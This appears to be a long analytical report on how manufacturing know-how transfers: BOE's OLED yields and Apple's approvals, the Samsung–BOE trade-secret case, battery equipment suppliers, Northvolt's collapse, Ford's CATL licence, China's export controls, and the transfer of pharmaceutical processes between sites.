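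Analysts also disagreed about the yield at the same fab, BOE's B7. CLSA, a Hong Kong broker, put it at over 60% in a report covered by OLED-Info's *CLSA*, and later at over 75%. The research firm DSCC thought it was about 50% (Mertens, 2019). Display Daily's *DSCC's Latest Smartphone Display Cost Report Adds Foldable, New Models* describes a sudden improvement that DSCC saw at the end of 2018, when BOE's shipments rose from under 125,000 panels a month to about a million. BOE told investors in 2021 that its yields were among the world's highest, but the claim covered only "mature products" (CnTechPost, 2021). UBI Research's *BOE B11 Achieves 35 Million iPhone Panel Shipments* gives the latest estimates.

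| Period | Panels | Yield | Who gave the figure | What counted as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | BOE | As low as 10% | MacroPolo | Not stated |
| Late 2018 | BOE, 6.39-inch | Over 30% | DSCC, in Display Daily | Not stated; Huawei took most of them |
| March 2019 | BOE, B7 | About 50%, or over 75% | DSCC and CLSA, in Mertens | Not stated |
| 2019 | BOE | 50–70% | MacroPolo | Not stated |
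| 2019 | Samsung | 80% | MacroPolo | Not stated |
| First half of 2020 | BOE, B11 | About 20% | Insiders, in The Elec | Not stated; BOE was seeking Apple's approval |
| March 2021 | BOE | Over 80% | BOE, in CnTechPost | Mature products only |
| 2025 | BOE, B11, LTPS | 90% | Assumed by UBI Research | Panels shipped for iPhones |
| 2025 | BOE, B11, LTPO | 60% | Assumed by UBI Research | Panels shipped for iPhones |

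UBI assumed the 2025 yields to check whether B11 had enough capacity for the roughly 35 million iPhone panels BOE shipped that year. With 32 million LTPS panels and 3 million LTPO panels, BOE would have had to start

32/0.90 + 3/0.60 ≈ 40.6 million panels,

or about 200,000 sheets of glass. UBI estimated that the fab processed about 390,000 sheets. If all of that glass had been for iPhones, the yield would have been only 40 to 45%. BOE probably used some of it for other customers and for trials, but shipments alone can't confirm the 90%.

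Estimates of B11's capacity are also a poor guide to its output. MacRumors' *China's BOE Planning 100M+ iPhone Comeback* (2025) estimated that BOE had enough module lines to make at least 100 million iPhone panels a year. The article's own inputs (8 million panels a month, 90% utilisation and an 85% yield) give about 73 million, and BOE shipped less than half of that.

A low yield didn't always make BOE's panels more expensive than Samsung's. MacroPolo cites an estimate that one percentage point of yield is worth $20 million a year in this kind of production. But DSCC calculated in 2020 that a 6.47-inch panel cost less to make in China than in Korea, even though Samsung had the higher yield (Mertens, 2020, *DSCC details the production cost and prices of flexible and foldable OLED*). Chinese makers had lower staff and depreciation costs, while Samsung's fabs were short of orders. Public money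 for the fabs probably helped BOE keep its lines running while it learned to use them.

### What Apple accepted

Apple's decisions are a useful outside test because Apple must approve both the sample panels and the line that will make them. BOE failed twice in 2020. B11 failed in June because of its 20% yield, and B7 failed in October after a review of about a month, according to MacRumors' *BOE Fails Apple's OLED Panel Validation for Second Time This Year* (2020). iClarified's *BOE Fails to Qualify as Apple OLED Supplier for the Second Time* (2020) reported that B7's panels fell "enormously" short. OLED-Info's *Will BOE start producing panels for Apple's iPhone 12?* reported that Apple later accepted BOE as a third supplier for the iPhone 12 and 12 mini but not for the Pro models.

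In 2022, Apple reportedly stopped production of some of BOE's iPhone 13 panels after finding that BOE had changed the design without permission. A year later, light leaked around the cut-outs in BOE's iPhone 15 panels, according to Laurence's *Des écrans OLED qui se brisent chez Apple*. BOE still shipped 43 million iPhone panels in 2024, but UBI Research counted only 6.6 million for the new iPhone 16.

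BOE won its first LTPO order from Apple in 2025, for iPhone 17 Pros sold in China. It had prepared to supply up to 10 million panels, but problems with reliability, yield and performance kept it from getting final approval, according to MacTrast. BOE had reportedly solved them by mid-November, but by then Apple had already given the order to Samsung. BOE does seem to have delivered some panels, since UBI put its share of the whole iPhone 17 series at 1.3 million out of almost 89 million, OLED-Info's *UBI* reported.

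Around November 2025, defects appeared at B11 in BOE's LTPO panels and also in the easier LTPS panels for the iPhone 15 and 16, which BOE had been shipping without much trouble. Display Daily's *BOE Yield Crisis Triggers Massive iPhone OLED Order Shift to Samsung Display* reported that Apple moved orders for millions of panels to Samsung. BOE had to stop making some models, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shifts iPhone OLED Orders to Samsung Amid BOE Troubles* (2026), but it remained the main supplier for the cheaper iPhone 17e.

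For the iPhone 18 Pro, Apple asked for LTPO+ displays, which use oxide both in the transistors that switch each pixel and in those that control its current (*Samsung dan LG Kuasai Layar iPhone 18 Pro*, 2026). BOE fell short of Apple's quality and yield requirements, according to iClarified's *BOE to Miss Out on iPhone 18 Pro OLED Orders* (2026). Chen reported in *Apple clears Samsung Display and LG Display OLED modules for iPhone 18* (2026) that Apple approved modules from Samsung and LG in June.

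TechNode (2026) described BOE's yields as improving and expected it to ship 35 million panels to Apple in 2026, including 8.2 million for the iPhone 17 Pro series. AppleInsider said BOE would ship at most 35 million, mostly for older models, compared with 146 million from Samsung. *Китайские экраны для iPhone оказались недостаточно качественными* (Jin, 2026) reported that BOE's share of Apple's OLED supply had fallen to 14% by September, mainly because of the poor quality of its LTPO panels.

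Apple's orders depend on things other than yield. An unnamed industry official quoted by AppleInsider thought Samsung's higher output in early 2026 came partly from stronger demand from Apple rather than from BOE's problems. *The Elec*, cited by OLED-Info, suggested Apple limited BOE's iPhone 17 Pro panels to China because it feared American trade restrictions.

### The trade-secret case

Those restrictions were possible because Samsung Display had accused BOE of using stolen know-how. The US International Trade Commission (ITC), which can block imports, opened an investigation in December 2023. According to Display Daily, Samsung argued that BOE had obtained its trade secrets through current and former employees of Toptec, a Samsung partner.

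In July 2025, a U.S. International Trade Commission judge found that BOE had misappropriated Samsung's trade secrets and had failed to prove that it developed them independently or could have derived them from public sources (*Issuance of Initial Determination on Violation of Section 337*, 2025). The judge recommended an import ban.

That was an initial determination, which the full Commission could still change. In September the Commission agreed to review parts of it, including whether Samsung had a US industry that BOE could have injured, but not the findings on misappropriation. Samsung and BOE settled in November and informed the Commission of the settlement 44 minutes before its final ruling was due, according to ip fray's *Samsung Display, BOE informed ITC of settlement only 44 minutes prior*. The Commission closed the case on 5 January 2026 and took no position on the findings under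 review, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Notice of a Commission Determination to Grant a Joint Motion to Terminate* (2026). It never issued a final ruling or an import ban. The reported payment of $700 million to $1 billion is a rumour.

In March 2025, the ITC found no violation by BOE in a separate patent case, according to *BOE Technology Scores Complete ITC Victory Against Samsung Display* (2025) by Orrick, the law firm that represented BOE.

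The ITC's notices identify the disputed secrets only by number, so their effect on BOE's yield is unknown. Even if BOE used them, its LTPO panels failed to win Apple's final approval a few months after the judge's decision.

### Machines or practice?

Samsung had an advantage in buying equipment. Canon Tokki, the Japanese company that dominates the market for OLED evaporation machines, could build only a few a year, and Samsung reportedly took most of them in the mid-2010s. The finest metal masks also came mainly from one Japanese supplier, Dai Nippon Printing. These shortages may have delayed BOE's start, and worse masks would have lowered its yield. But these problems don't easily explain why B7's yield tripled in one quarter, or why B11 began failing in late 2025 to make panels it had made successfully before.

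Samsung also had far more practice. It held 98.3% of the flexible OLED market when BOE was about to start production at its B7 plant, according to IHS figures reported by CDRinfo. BOE was expected to make only about 10,000 panels a month at first, which would give its engineers few chances to find and correct rare faults.

Experience at one BOE fab didn't carry over easily to the next. At the end of 2018, DSCC's chief executive, Ross Young, expected the better yield at B7 to help BOE start production at B11. B11 opened in 2019 with the same design capacity as B7, but its yield was about 20% in the first half of 2020 and still behind B7's that September. Apple's strict requirements may have lowered B11's yield. The Elec described the two fabs as rivals under different managers, so they may have shared less than Intel's factories did under Copy Exactly.

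Apple's strict specifications explain why BOE's yield on iPhone panels was low, but not why it was lower than Samsung's and LG's, since they had to meet the same requirements. Frequent design changes probably hurt BOE more than its rivals because BOE started work on each new panel later. In September 2020 it was still seeking approval to supply screens for refurbished iPhone 12s, while Samsung and LG were already developing panels for the next year's phones.

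By 2025 BOE had probably closed most of the gap for LTPS panels, although the failures that winter suggest its production was less stable than Samsung's. A large gap remained for LTPO panels, mainly because BOE couldn't reliably make panels that Apple would accept, even though it had bought the capacity. UBI reported that B11 could process 30,000 LTPO sheets a month. At 200 panels a sheet and a 60% yield, that would give 3.6 million panels a month, almost three times what UBI thought BOE had supplied for the entire iPhone 17 series.

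At BOE's newest fab, the Gen 8.6 plant in Chengdu, sheets of glass had been cracking or breaking in the machines for about six months by October 2026, and BOE had not found the cause, according to menow.fr's *iPad OLED : un problème de verre qui se brise*. Each breakage can stop a machine for half a day to a day while staff remove the fragments and check for damage. The real breakage rate isn't public, but insiders said two or three sheets in a thousand would be enough to disrupt mass production. At the fab's design capacity, that would mean 64 to 96 breakages a month. MacRumors' *iPad Air OLED Panel Orders Could Be Split With BOE in 2027* (2026) reported that industry sources don't expect BOE to supply screens for Apple's MacBook Pro until after 2028.

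## How much know-how comes with the equipment?

Battery and display makers buy most of their machines from specialist suppliers, many of which also sell to their competitors. So some of what one manufacturer learns is built into the machines that others buy. This helps explain how companies with little experience can start making cells or panels. It doesn't ensure that they make good ones, because a supplier usually knows its machine much better than it knows the customer's product.

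### What a supplier passes on

The design of the machine that coats metal foil with slurry in a battery plant includes fixes for faults that earlier customers found. For example, if the coating used to come out too thick at the edges, the maker may have reshaped the slot that the slurry flows through, and the next customer benefits without hearing of the problem. This kind of know-how is the easiest to transfer because nobody at the new plant has to learn it.

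The supplier also provides a starting recipe of temperatures, speeds and pressures that worked with some other material. The customer's engineers must adjust it to their own slurry. The supplier can give only limited help, because its other customers keep their best settings secret and may forbid it to share them.

Customers usually test a machine in the supplier's workshop before it ships and again at their own plant, and they often hold back part of the price until it passes. These acceptance tests check speed and precision well, but they are too short to catch faults that appear only as finished battery cells age.

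Much of the other know-how arrives with the supplier's field engineers, who install the machine and get it running. An engineer who has started the same model at ten plants may recognise a fault that the manual doesn't mention. Most of the Koreans detained at the LG-Hyundai site in Georgia worked for suppliers, which is one reason they were so hard to replace. For as long as the machine runs, the customer depends on the supplier for spare parts and software updates, some of which include fixes from other plants.

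### One machine or a whole line

A company that buys its machines separately can choose the best one for each step, but it has to make them work together. Breakdowns add up, as they did with Tesla's robotic lifters. If ten linked machines each work 95% of the time, all ten may be running only about 60% of the time, even though every supplier has delivered what it promised. Suppliers can also blame each other for defects. A streaky coating, for example, might come from the coating machine or from lumpy slurry made in another company's mixer.

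A company can instead buy a complete line from one supplier, which fits the machines together, provides the software that links them and takes responsibility for the line's output. This suits a newcomer with few engineers. But the newcomer then depends heavily on that supplier, and its engineers may never learn why the line is set up as it is. The contract also needs to define "complete" carefully, because a supplier may leave out the dry rooms or promise a production speed but not a yield.

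Wuxi Lead, a Chinese company that became known for its winding machines, now sells complete battery lines. CATL is one of its largest customers, and Volkswagen chose it as a supplier for PowerCo. Its rivals include Yinghe in China and several South Korean companies that specialise in particular steps. In 2022 three German machine makers, Dürr, Grob and Manz, agreed to offer complete lines together, but Manz filed for insolvency at the end of 2024.

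Chinese machine makers have had far more practice than European ones. The IEA estimates that global battery manufacturing capacity was more than 4,000 gigawatt-hours at the end of 2025, with over 80% of it in China and 6 to 7% in the European Union. At ten gigawatt-hours per line, that would be more than 320 lines in China and about 26 in the EU. Each new line gives the machine maker another chance to find faults and fix them in the next model.

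### Displays: machines, licences and people

The display industry shows how far this kind of learning can spread. *Managing New Industry Creation* (2001), a history of the industry's early years by Thomas Murtha, Stefanie Lenway and Jeffrey Hart, describes how panel makers and their suppliers developed each generation of machines together, mostly in Japan. Foreign companies could take part if they had staff there. Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, worked with Japanese customers to develop machines for depositing thin films, which it could then sell to newcomers elsewhere.

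John Mathews explained in *Strategy and the Crystal Cycle* (2005) why newcomers often entered the panel industry during slumps. Established panel makers cut their spending when prices fell, which left toolmakers needing new customers and made engineers easier to hire. South Korean companies entered in the first half of the 1990s, and several Taiwanese companies followed around the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. Japanese panel makers were short of money by then and more willing to license their technology.

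The licences show that newcomers to LCD production thought machines weren't enough. Chi Mei, in Taiwan, took a licence from Fujitsu, and Chunghwa Picture Tubes took one from Mitsubishi. In 2003 BOE bought Hydis, the LCD business of the Korean chip maker Hynix, and so acquired working production lines and the people who ran them. The spread of LCD production from Japan to Korea, Taiwan and China is therefore good evidence that toolmakers helped, but it does little to show that a company could learn the process from them alone.

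When BOE ordered deposition machines for its first Gen 10.5 fab, in Hefei, no company had run a line on glass sheets of that size, so no earlier customer could have found the faults peculiar to it. BOE's president said that a fast ramp and a high yield were priorities, and that BOE chose the supplier for their past successes together and for its support in China (Applied Materials (2016)). The president was praising service and shared experience as well as the machines, though praise is to be expected in a supplier's press release.

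The Hefei fab still filled quickly, so most of what BOE and its suppliers had learned on smaller sheets probably still applied. BOE's flexible OLED fabs had much more trouble, only partly because the best evaporation machines, made by Canon Tokki, were in short supply.

### Northvolt's plant in Skellefteå

Northvolt, a Swedish start-up founded by former Tesla executives, tried to become a large cell maker without the backing of an experienced battery company. In 2019 it agreed to buy equipment worth about 1.9 billion yuan (roughly $280 million) from Wuxi Lead. South Korean companies supplied other machines, and Siemens and ABB helped with automation. Northvolt made its first cell at Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, in December 2021.

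The plant was to make 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year in its first phase and 60 when complete. In 2023, its second full year, it reportedly made less than 1% of the first-phase target, or under 0.16 gigawatt-hours. That is enough for fewer than 2,700 cars with 60-kilowatt-hour batteries. In June 2024, BMW cancelled an order worth two billion euros because the cells were so late.

Northvolt filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025. It had raised more than $10 billion and left more than $8 billion of debt, according to the Bulgarian business site Money.bg (*След краха на европейската надежда за батерии*, 2026). Cell production at Skellefteå ended that summer.

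Lyten, a Californian company that develops lithium-sulphur batteries, completed its purchase of the plant in February 2026. Lyten's chairman expected to deliver the first cells in the third quarter, according to Omni's *Lyten* (2026). By the end of October, the date had slipped to early 2027. The plant then had about 300 employees, most of them from Northvolt, according to Evertiq's *Lyten söker partner för katodtillverkning i Skellefteå* (2026).

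### Why did Northvolt fail?

Northvolt employees who spoke to journalists blamed poor management, overspending and too much reliance on Chinese machinery, among other things. The company cited higher capital costs and weaker demand, but also admitted serious problems in ramping up production.

Bad machines alone can't easily explain Northvolt's failure. Wuxi Lead is a major supplier to Chinese battery plants, where average yields are well above 90%, according to the IEA's *Global battery markets are growing strongly* (2026). Its machines may still have worked badly in Sweden, partly because the operators lacked experience. The machines need people who can set and repair them, and Northvolt's operators often had no common language with Wuxi Lead's technicians.

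LG had long experience and could send its own experts, but it still needed about two years to get the yield at Wrocław close to 90%. Northvolt had to learn the process, the machines and the product at once, and it had no older plant from which to bring in staff or supply customers in the meantime.

Northvolt also took on too much. While Skellefteå was struggling, the company was planning or building cell plants in Germany, Canada and Gothenburg and trying to make its own cathode material (the active material in the positive electrode). When co-founder Peter Carlsson resigned as chief executive in November 2024, he said he should have slowed the expansion earlier.

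About 260 million euros had gone into construction at the German site alone, and 50 million into land, without it making a cell, according to Money.bg. dpa-AFX's *Lyten bekennt sich zur Übernahme der Northvolt-Baustelle* (2026) reported that the federal and state governments recovered only 153 million euros of a 600-million-euro loan for the site. These sums are small beside the $10 billion Northvolt had raised, so its many projects may have hurt it as much by dividing its managers and few experienced engineers as by using up its money.

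Inexperience seems to explain the most about Northvolt's problems, because it would have made the machines harder to run and managers more likely to misjudge how many plants they could start. Weak demand explains less, since BMW had ordered cells that Northvolt couldn't deliver.

Lyten's restart of Northvolt's factory will partly test whether the equipment was to blame, since Lyten has the same building and many of the same machines. It has also given up one of Northvolt's ambitions and is importing cathode material from China and South Korea while it looks for a partner to make it on site. "We need someone who is experienced," the head of its Swedish business said. If Lyten soon makes good cells, it will be harder to blame the machines, although Northvolt's engineers had already spent more than three years improving them.

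A failure would be harder to interpret, because problems with Lyten's technology, customer contracts or financing could stop the plant even if its machines worked. Frederic Hauge, founder of the bankrupt Norwegian battery maker Morrow, has criticised all three, according to Evertiq's *Hård kritik mot Lyten* (2026).

Northvolt is an extreme case of a common problem. North American firms, too, have evidently found battery capacity much easier to buy than to use. Excluding joint ventures with Asian companies, they owned more than 35% of US battery capacity in 2025, mostly because of Tesla, but the IEA found that they made only about 3% of the batteries in electric vehicles sold that year. Some of that capacity is new and may still be ramping up.

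### Ford buys the process as well

Ford has tried to avoid this problem at its battery plant in Marshall, Michigan, by licensing CATL's LFP cell technology. Ford owns the plant and employs the workers, while CATL also provides services under contract. Ford's Alan Clarke called CATL the best supplier to help the company learn the chemistry quickly, according to ABC Money's *Ford starts shipping CATL battery cells from Michigan plant* (2026).

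A licence of this kind can cover know-how that a machine maker lacks, such as how to mix the slurry for a particular cell and which coating faults matter. Ford also gets help from people who have made the same kind of cell in very large numbers. The arrangement is more like a technology transfer between two sites than an equipment purchase.

Using CATL's technology didn't make Ford's battery plant a quick project. Ford announced the plant in February 2023 and began production in October 2026, after halving the planned capacity to 20 gigawatt-hours a year (dpa-AFX's *Ford Starts U.S. Battery Production With CATL Technology* (2026)). The first cells shipped in November for pre-production pickups. Ford says the plant can make 40 cells a minute, which is among the fastest rates outside China for this type of cell, but without a yield figure, that rate doesn't show how well the technology transfer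 worked.

The licence also carries a political risk. The US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said his department was "deeply alarmed" by Ford's reliance on CATL. Chinese officials could object too, and they can restrict what Chinese companies supply to plants abroad.

### China's export controls

On 9 October 2025 China announced that exporters would need a government licence to sell certain battery machines, materials and technologies abroad. China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 海关总署公告2025年第58号* (2025), known in English as Announcement No. 58, lists these machines for making lithium-ion cells:

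- winding and stacking machines;
- machines that inject the electrolyte;
- hot presses;
- equipment for the first charge and for measuring each cell's capacity.

The list does not include machines for mixing and coating electrodes, although those steps are among the hardest to copy. But a plant can't finish a cell without a winding or stacking machine, however good its electrodes are. A buyer could look for these machines in Japan or South Korea, though it would probably pay more and wait longer.

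The controls on know-how are narrower than those on machines. They cover technology for making cells that store at least 300 watt-hours per kilogram, whereas the IEA puts the latest NCM cells at up to 265 and LFP cells at up to 205. The announcement therefore wouldn't require a licence for the know-how behind most of today's car batteries. It would require one for several processes used to make graphite electrode material, and for exports of high-density LFP cathode material. Chinese companies make nearly all of the world's LFP cathode material, so a foreign plant with all its machines in place could still run short of it.

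The controls require a licence rather than banning exports, and officials could approve most applications, but the process could still cause delays. Exporters of uncontrolled goods that resemble controlled ones would have to declare the exact specifications, and customs could hold a shipment while checking them, according to Enviliance's *China Imposes Export Control on Goods Related to Lithium Batteries* (2025). Chinese battery makers would face the same rules when equipping their own plants abroad. SMM's *How Will China's Impending Lithium Battery & Artificial Graphite Anode Export Control* (2025) predicted that the controls would affect progress on those plants.

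None of this has yet happened under Announcement No. 58. China suspended it on 7 November 2025, the day before it was to take effect (ChemRadar's *Announcement No. 58 of 2025* (2025)), after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. UDN's *川習APEC峰會鋪路 中國延長暫停稀土等出口管制2個月* (2026) reported that on 9 November 2026 China extended the one-year suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027.

The two countries' trade truce expires on the same day. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that they were negotiating an extension in late November when the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods.

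In July 2025, China had also restricted exports of some technology for making cathode material, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025) reported. The suspension doesn't cover those restrictions.

The two-month extension is too short for anyone planning a factory. A company that orders Chinese winding machines in late November 2026 can't know whether the supplier will need a licence by the time the machines are ready to ship.

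## How is a drug process moved between regulated sites?

When Ford licensed CATL's battery technology, the two companies could decide between themselves what counted as a successful transfer. A drug company that moves production of a medicine to a new site also has to satisfy regulators in every country where it sells the medicine. The regulators want proof that the new site makes an equivalent product, but they don't require an identical plant.

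The World Health Organization's guideline on technology transfer (WHO 2022) divides the work into four phases: initiation, proposal, transfer and review. Regulators and drug companies also write common rules through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Under Q10, the ICH guideline on quality systems, the knowledge passed on in a transfer is the basis for the new site's controls and for validation, which proves that the process works there.

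### An antibody changes site

A company that makes an antibody, a large protein, in hamster cells commonly allows one and a half to two and a half years to transfer the process to a second, existing plant. The schedule below is illustrative and includes a simple tablet for comparison.

| Step | Antibody (months after the decision) | Simple tablet (months after the decision) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge package, gap and risk analysis | 0–4 | 0–1 |
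| Equipment fitting | 2–11 | 1–3 |
| Transfer of test methods | 4–10 | 1–3 |
| Engineering batches | 11–14 | 3–4 |
| Validation batches | 14–18 | 4–5 |
| Comparability and stability data | 14–21 | 4–8 |
| Regulatory filing and inspection | 21–25 | 8–9 |
| Release of the first batches | 25–26 | 9–10 |

The antibody's steps add up to 38 months of work but take only 26, because several overlap. The laboratories can transfer the test methods while engineers fit the tanks, and they can start comparing the product as soon as the first validation batch is ready. Validation cannot start until the equipment has passed its checks.

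The knowledge package contains the recipe, the specifications of the raw materials, the records of past batches and faults, and the reasons for the chosen settings. The sending site also ships frozen vials of the cells, which nobody could recreate from a document. Engineers from both sites then compare the two plants in detail (the gap analysis) and rank the differences by how much they could harm the product.

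The receiving site might use a larger tank, which can't match a smaller one in every respect. In tanks of the same shape, the stirring power per litre is proportional to N³D², where N is the stirring speed and D is the stirrer's diameter. If D doubles, keeping the power per litre constant means cutting N to 2^(−2/3), or 63%, of its old value. The stirrer's tips, whose speed is proportional to ND, then move 26% faster, which may be rougher on the cells. Engineers have to decide whether power per litre or tip speed matters more and test their choice in small tanks.

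To transfer the test methods, both laboratories test samples from the same batches, and their results have to agree within limits set in advance. Without this check, a later difference in results could come from the test rather than the medicine. The plant then makes engineering batches, which are full-size practice runs that it usually doesn't sell. Growing enough cells from a frozen vial to fill a large tank takes about a month, production takes another two weeks, and purification takes about a week. A fault in the last step can therefore waste almost two months of work.

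### How many batches prove a process?

The plant makes its validation batches under normal conditions with its usual staff, but takes far more samples than in routine production. Under *Process Validation* (2011), a guideline from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a company must complete this stage before it sells the medicine, with rare exceptions such as drug shortages. It can then sell the validation batches if they are good enough.

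Companies traditionally made three validation batches, though the FDA's guideline sets no number. Three successes alone are weak evidence that a process is reliable. If each batch has a probability p of being good, the chance of three good batches in a row is p³, which is about 5% when p = 0.37. Three good batches therefore show with 95% confidence only that the process works more than 37% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it works more than 90% of the time would take 29 good batches in a row.

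The company therefore has to rely on what it already knows, such as years of results from the sending site. A white paper from ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, suggests ways to use that kind of knowledge to justify the number of batches, including after a change of site. A company that copies an established process therefore has an advantage over one that starts a new one. But the new site has to keep sampling heavily after validation until it has enough data to know how much its batches normally vary.

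### Highly similar, but not identical

The comparability study checks whether the medicine is still the same. The European Medicines Agency's *Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products* (2005), its edition of ICH guideline Q5E, defines comparable products as "highly similar" rather than identical. The company must also know enough about the medicine to predict that any remaining differences won't make it less safe or effective.

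For an antibody, laboratories compare the protein's folded shape, attached sugars, impurities and biological activity. They may need to measure the same property with several methods that work on different principles, because any one method could miss a change. The usual release tests aren't enough, because they confirm routine quality and don't describe the molecule fully. The company also can't normally widen its limits to let the new batches pass.

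Laboratory data are often enough. If they show a difference that might do harm, the company may need studies in animals or patients, which can add a year or more. Even a product that seems significantly safer or more effective than the old one may not count as comparable, and the EMA advises the company to consult its regulator in that case.

Genzyme, an American biotechnology company, failed this test with Myozyme, an enzyme for a rare muscle disease. It wanted to move production from 160-litre tanks to 2,000-litre ones, but in 2008 the FDA decided that differences in the sugars attached to the enzyme made it a different product. Genzyme had to apply for a separate approval, which it received in 2010 under the name Lumizyme. European regulators accepted the larger scale.

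Q5E applies only when a single manufacturer, or its contractor, can compare the old and new products directly. A rival that built an identical plant without access to the original company's data would have to seek approval for its own version of the medicine.

### Filing and inspection

The FDA treats moving the production of a biological medicine to another site as a major change, which it must approve before the company sells anything made there. It aims to decide within four months. Other countries' regulators make their own decisions, so a company may have to keep the old site running for some markets after others have accepted the new one.

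ICH guideline Q12, from 2019, allows a company to settle part of this in advance by agreeing with the regulator on a protocol that sets out which tests the new site must pass. If the site passes, the company may be able to use a quicker type of filing. This should be most useful to a company that plans several copies, because it can design one protocol for more than one site.

The regulator may also inspect the plant. The FDA's drug centre first decides whether it needs an inspection before approval or can assess the site remotely. It may also inspect after approval, mainly to check validation and later manufacturing changes, according to Akin's *ConOps 2.0* (2026), a law firm's summary of procedures in force since 21 October 2026. Reports from some partner regulators, including those of the EU and Britain, can meet certain legal inspection requirements, but remote assessments under the FDA's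 statutory powers can't, according to Arnold & Porter's *Root Causes Updates And Insights On Quality And Inspections* (2026).

After approval, the plant's quality staff still have to review the records and test results of every batch before releasing it. For an injection, the standard sterility test alone takes 14 days.

### Why a tablet is easier

A simple tablet contains a small molecule that chemists can identify completely. Machines mix it with other powders, press the mixture and sometimes coat the tablets, all within days. If a batch fails, the plant can soon make another.

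The main risk is that tablets from the new site dissolve at a different rate. Laboratories measure the percentage of the drug that has dissolved at several times and calculate

f₂ = 50 × log₁₀(100 / √(1 + d²)),

where d² is the average of the squared differences between the old and new percentages. Identical results give 100. A difference of ten percentage points at every time gives about 50, which is the usual minimum for calling two tablets similar.

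For an ordinary fast-dissolving tablet, the FDA doesn't ask for a new study in people just because the site has changed. The filing for a well-understood product may need only three months of stability data from one batch, and the company can usually begin sales 30 days after filing unless the agency objects.

### What equivalence makes easier and harder

Because regulators accept different machines, a drug company can use an existing plant, hire a contractor, buy newer equipment or switch from steel tanks to disposable plastic ones. Copy Exactly would rule out most of these choices. They matter most when the company needs capacity and can't wait for a new building.

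The drawback is that the company has to justify every difference that could affect the product, and each difference is another possible cause to investigate when something goes wrong. Approval also covers only one medicine at one site, so moving ten medicines to the same plant requires a separate filing for each.

Building an exact copy of a plant wouldn't avoid most of this work, because the copy would still have different water, air and staff and would have to make its own validation batches. Intel's customers stopped asking for lengthy requalification because its lines were so alike, but drug regulators have reduced their requirements less for matching plants.

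In July 2026, the FDA proposed letting small production units in different places register as a single establishment if they were "equivalent in design and operation", made the same drugs and shared one quality unit, according to Mondaq's *Root Causes*. Companies could then add or move units with less paperwork. The proposal is limited to registration, so it wouldn't in itself excuse a new unit from validation.

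### The COVID-19 transfers

During the COVID-19 pandemic, companies attempted many transfers at once and much faster than usual.

#### Moderna and Lonza

On 1 May 2020, Moderna and Lonza, a Swiss contract manufacturer, agreed that Lonza would help make Moderna's vaccine. They planned to start transferring the process in June and to make the first batches at Lonza's plant in Portsmouth, New Hampshire, in July. The FDA authorised the vaccine, including material from Portsmouth, on 18 December, less than eight months after the agreement.

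Moderna's process was well suited to a quick move. The active ingredient is mRNA, a molecule that carries genetic instructions, and the plant makes it with enzymes instead of living cells. A production run takes days rather than weeks, so engineers could correct mistakes sooner. Lonza also had buildings ready for the new lines.

Reaching full output took longer. Moderna and Lonza had spoken of making up to a billion doses a year, but that assumed a dose of 50 micrograms, and the authorised dose was 100. In April 2021 Moderna cut its deliveries to several countries because its European supply chain was producing less than expected. Lonza was short of trained staff at its Swiss plant in Visp, and Swiss media reported that the food company Nestlé would lend it some.

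#### AstraZeneca's uneven sites

AstraZeneca grew its vaccine, a modified virus, in living human cells at plants around the world. In January 2021 its chief executive, Pascal Soriot, said the best site's yield was three times the worst site's. Yield here means the amount of vaccine per batch, not the share of units that pass inspection. He said British production had similar problems but had started about three months earlier, which left more time to fix them.

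By the end of March, AstraZeneca had delivered only about 30 million doses to the EU, a quarter of the 120 million scheduled in its contract. A main reason was low output at a plant in Belgium. Deliveries also fell short because British plants supplied Britain first and the EMA didn't approve a Dutch site, Halix in Leiden, until 26 March.

Comparability studies show that two sites make the same vaccine, but they don't prevent this kind of shortfall, because a site can pass while making a third as much as the other. AstraZeneca's network recovered, and the company and its partners had supplied two billion doses by November 2021.

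#### Contamination in Baltimore

Emergent BioSolutions, an American contract manufacturer, made two modified-virus vaccines at its Bayview plant in Baltimore, one for Johnson & Johnson and one for AstraZeneca. In early 2021 the AstraZeneca virus contaminated a batch of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and Emergent had to discard material for up to 15 million doses.

The US government put Johnson & Johnson in charge of production in April and moved AstraZeneca's vaccine out. FDA inspectors found that staff had not always followed the rules for moving people and waste between areas, and that training was inadequate. Production stopped that month and resumed at the end of July. A congressional investigation concluded in 2022 that the plant's failures had wasted nearly 400 million doses.

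The contamination doesn't show that either company's recipe was hard to transfer. Johnson & Johnson was making the same vaccine in the Netherlands. Emergent was trying to start two similar products in one plant with too few experienced people, and government reviewers had warned about its staffing in June 2020. Johnson & Johnson's quality tests found the contamination too late to save the doses but before the batch went into vials, so none of it reached patients.

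#### Working at risk and quicker review

Companies and governments saved time partly by working at risk, or paying for a step before knowing whether it would be needed. Moderna's first results from its large trial came on 16 November 2020. If the company had waited for them before signing with Lonza, the transfer would have started about six and a half months later. The US government made this easier by paying for much of the development and ordering doses in advance.

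Faster review saved roughly as much time again. The FDA authorised Moderna's vaccine 18 days after the application, whereas even a priority review normally takes at least six months. Regulators had already examined some of the data as the company produced it. The EMA's conditional approval in January 2021 also allowed Moderna to supply some of its comparability and validation data later.

These savings can't be added together to get the time saved per site, because the second comes from approving a new vaccine rather than a new plant. Working at risk also left Emergent with vast numbers of unusable doses and AstraZeneca with delivery promises that its new sites couldn't meet. Faster review mainly required regulators to give these products priority over others, which they couldn't do for every medicine.

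### Making more obesity medicine

In 2022, demand outgrew supply for semaglutide, from the Danish company Novo Nordisk, and tirzepatide, from the American company Eli Lilly. Both are GLP-1 medicines, which imitate gut hormones to lower blood sugar and appetite. The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in late 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld both decisions in August 2026.

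Much of the difficulty was in filling sterile injection pens rather than making the active ingredients. In December 2024, Novo Nordisk's parent bought Catalent, a large contract manufacturer, and Novo Nordisk took over three of its filling plants for $11 billion. Buying working plants avoids the wait for permits and construction, but the company still has to transfer its products to each one.

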